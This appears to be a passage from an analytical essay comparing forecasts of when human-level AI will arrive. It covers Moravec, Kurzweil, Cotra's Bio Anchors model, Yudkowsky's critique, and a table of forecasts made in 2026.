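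Kurzweil's target was 200 times Moravec's, yet he gave an earlier date because his forecast implies a shorter doubling time. A ten-billion-fold increase takes about 33 doublings, which over 26 years is one every nine months or a little more. No measured series for computing power per dollar has sustained a pace close to that. Nvidia's RTX 4090, on sale in 2023 for $1,599, does about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second at 16 bits. Per $1,000, that is roughly a hundredth of what Kurzweil predicted.

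His better-known dates are 2029, for a machine that matches human intelligence, and 2045, for what he calls the singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the singularity as the point when the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He kept both dates in a sequel in 2024. His test for 2029 is the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell the machine from a person. The robot Moravec forecasts for 2040 also has to cook dinner, so even if the 2029 forecast came true, it might not be much evidence for Moravec's.

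Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004 why the trend should stay on the same curve for decades after machines matched people, since machines that think thousands of times faster than engineers ought to design chips faster too. Kurzweil answered that the machines' research is what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky found this unconvincing, because the trend depends on how fast people think and work, and would have to change if something else did the thinking. His objection exposes a weakness in any forecast that runs past human level, including the later part of Kurzweil's, but it doesn't affect Moravec's date for reaching that level.

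### From running compute to training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a forecast that replaced the computing power needed to run a mind with the amount needed to train one. Her method, known as Bio Anchors, works roughly like this:

1. Estimate the running compute of a human brain. Cotra used Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s.
2. Estimate how much training would produce a system of that size. Treating childhood as training gives 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, about 30 years, or 10^24 operations. Other versions extrapolate from how much data neural networks need as they grow. The most extreme version counts everything that animals' nervous systems computed during evolution, more than 10^40 operations.
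3. Give each estimate a weight, according to how plausible it seems.
4. Forecast the largest training run that a developer could afford each year, allowing for bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms, and see when it is large enough.

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

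The change to training compute fills a gap in Moravec's argument, since he never estimated how much learning a humanlike robot would need. But the childhood figure is too low for present methods. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much training compute, yet it can't do everything a 30-year-old can. At Moravec's own figure of 10^14 operations a second, 30 years comes to about 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training the robot model π0.5 took 60% of that, yet π0.5 sometimes needs several attempts to pick up a plate.

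The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast again in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He concludes that Cotra predicted the growth of spending and the fall in chip prices well, but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed about 30% a year, based mainly on Hernandez and Brown's results on image recognition. In 2025, John Crox used figures from Epoch AI to put the improvement at 200% a year. Together with the growth in hardware, this meant that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

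A version of the date formula shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to cross as about twelve factors of ten, which takes

12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth) years.

The date falls 21.6 years after 2020 with 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years after with 10.7-fold growth, so the correction brings it forward by about ten years. In a 2023 update of Tom Davidson's model, Crox used Epoch AI's figures and the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

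The 200% figure is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2.1-fold gain a year, or 110%, for large training budgets. With the same hardware growth, that gives 13.7 years, or about 2034. Alexander also judges the corrected model partly by its agreement with what forecasters now believe, and the 2030 date can't yet be checked against events.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argues that all of these forecasts share one mistake. He thinks the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing but nothing comparable for the other two factors.

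The objection is easier to see in the formula. Suppose the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every *d* years, while better methods halve the computing a mind needs every *h* years. The gap then closes from both sides:

years to go = log₂(needed now ÷ available now) ÷ (1/*d* + 1/*h*).

If the gap is 20 doublings, and computing power doubles every two years while the amount needed halves every two years, the wait is 20 years instead of 40. But "needed now" means the computing that today's researchers would need with today's knowledge. We can't get that number from biology, because the brain shows only how much computing evolution used, with methods unlike any engineer's.

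Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often fails, so he expects that a good enough design would need less computing than the brain.

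The comparison with watts is slightly unfair to Moravec, because his retina calculation already converted from biology to computers by using the instruction counts of working vision programs. The objection is stronger against his extrapolation to the other 99.99% of the brain, for which he had no working programs to compare.

Yudkowsky also imagines Moravec replying that evolution is a blind designer, so once engineers have as much computing power as evolution used, they should be able to work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, supercomputers should already match the agility and vision of spiders. Robots today have the same difficulty matching the mouse.

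Defenders of biological estimates often answer that they at least set bounds. In the essay, the character Humbali says that human-level AI is unlikely while the top supercomputers do only 10^7 operations a second, and that it would be surprising not to have it by the time they reach 10^19. Yudkowsky replies that a range this wide will often contain the right answer by luck. It spans 40 doublings, or 60 years at 18 months per doubling. By his count, ten of Google's AI computing clusters reached the upper figure in 2021. Five years later, nobody has built a robot with human abilities, so the upper bound has already failed for robots.

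Yudkowsky's account of Moravec's prediction is unreliable. He imagines Moravec announcing in 1988 that *Mind Children* predicts strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". The book actually predicts a $10 million supercomputer with the necessary speed near 2010, and a $1,000 version in 2030. Since Moravec tied progress to the computers that ordinary researchers could use, he had no reason to expect a mind as soon as one supercomputer was fast enough. He did predict smart machines by 2010 in the 1978 essay, but he based that prediction on the history of evolution and technology.

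Yudkowsky adds that supercomputers reached 10^13 operations a second in 2008, which is also wrong. According to Moravec, several had passed that speed by the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The hardware described in *Mind Children* therefore existed well before 2010 and cost less than $10 million. The earlier date strengthens Yudkowsky's argument, because no humanlike mind appeared with the hardware.

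Critics still disagree about how much of the method survives. Alexander thinks Cotra's model was mostly sound, because progress since 2020 has come from computing power and measurable improvements in algorithms, without the change of approach that Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that estimating the computing needed is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised her model, improved it mainly by replacing the biological estimates with estimates of his own. If so, later forecasters kept the method's accounting of budgets, chips and algorithms but dropped the biological estimates inherited from Moravec.

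### Forecasts in 2026

Current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the next century, largely because people define human-level AI differently. For Moravec's question, the important difference is whether the machine has to do physical work.

| Forecast | Median date | Does the definition include physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, as implied by its doubling time | 2027 to early 2028 | No |
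| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | One task, assembling a detailed model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | No |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | 2047 | Yes |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | 2116 | Yes |

The first row also uses the date formula. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. A model it evaluated in March 2026 scored at least 16 hours. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at AI Futures estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. According to Alexander, they guess that AI will start seriously improving itself once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Going from 16 hours to three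 working weeks takes 2.9 doublings, or about a year. Reaching three working months takes five, or a little under two years. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks are also mostly programming, so this date has very little to do with robots.

The dates from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, come from a list of questions from July 2026. The harder question also includes tougher tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, so the four years between the two dates aren't only the time forecasters expect robots to take. A robot that assembles one model car from instructions would also be a long way from a universal robot.

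The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a machine could meet it without being able to handle objects. The forecast dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of its arrival by the experts' median date is therefore about 40%, and the date by which they think it more likely than not is somewhat later than 2050.

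In an older survey, from late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers the question closest to Moravec's. Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) a median date of 2047 for machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. That falls between the 2040 of Moravec's 1999 article and the 2053 implied by his 2003 one.

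But the researchers surveyed gave 2116 as the date when machines could fully take over every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so this date should be close to the 2047 date. The 69-year difference suggests that many researchers had no settled view. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one given in a 2022 survey.
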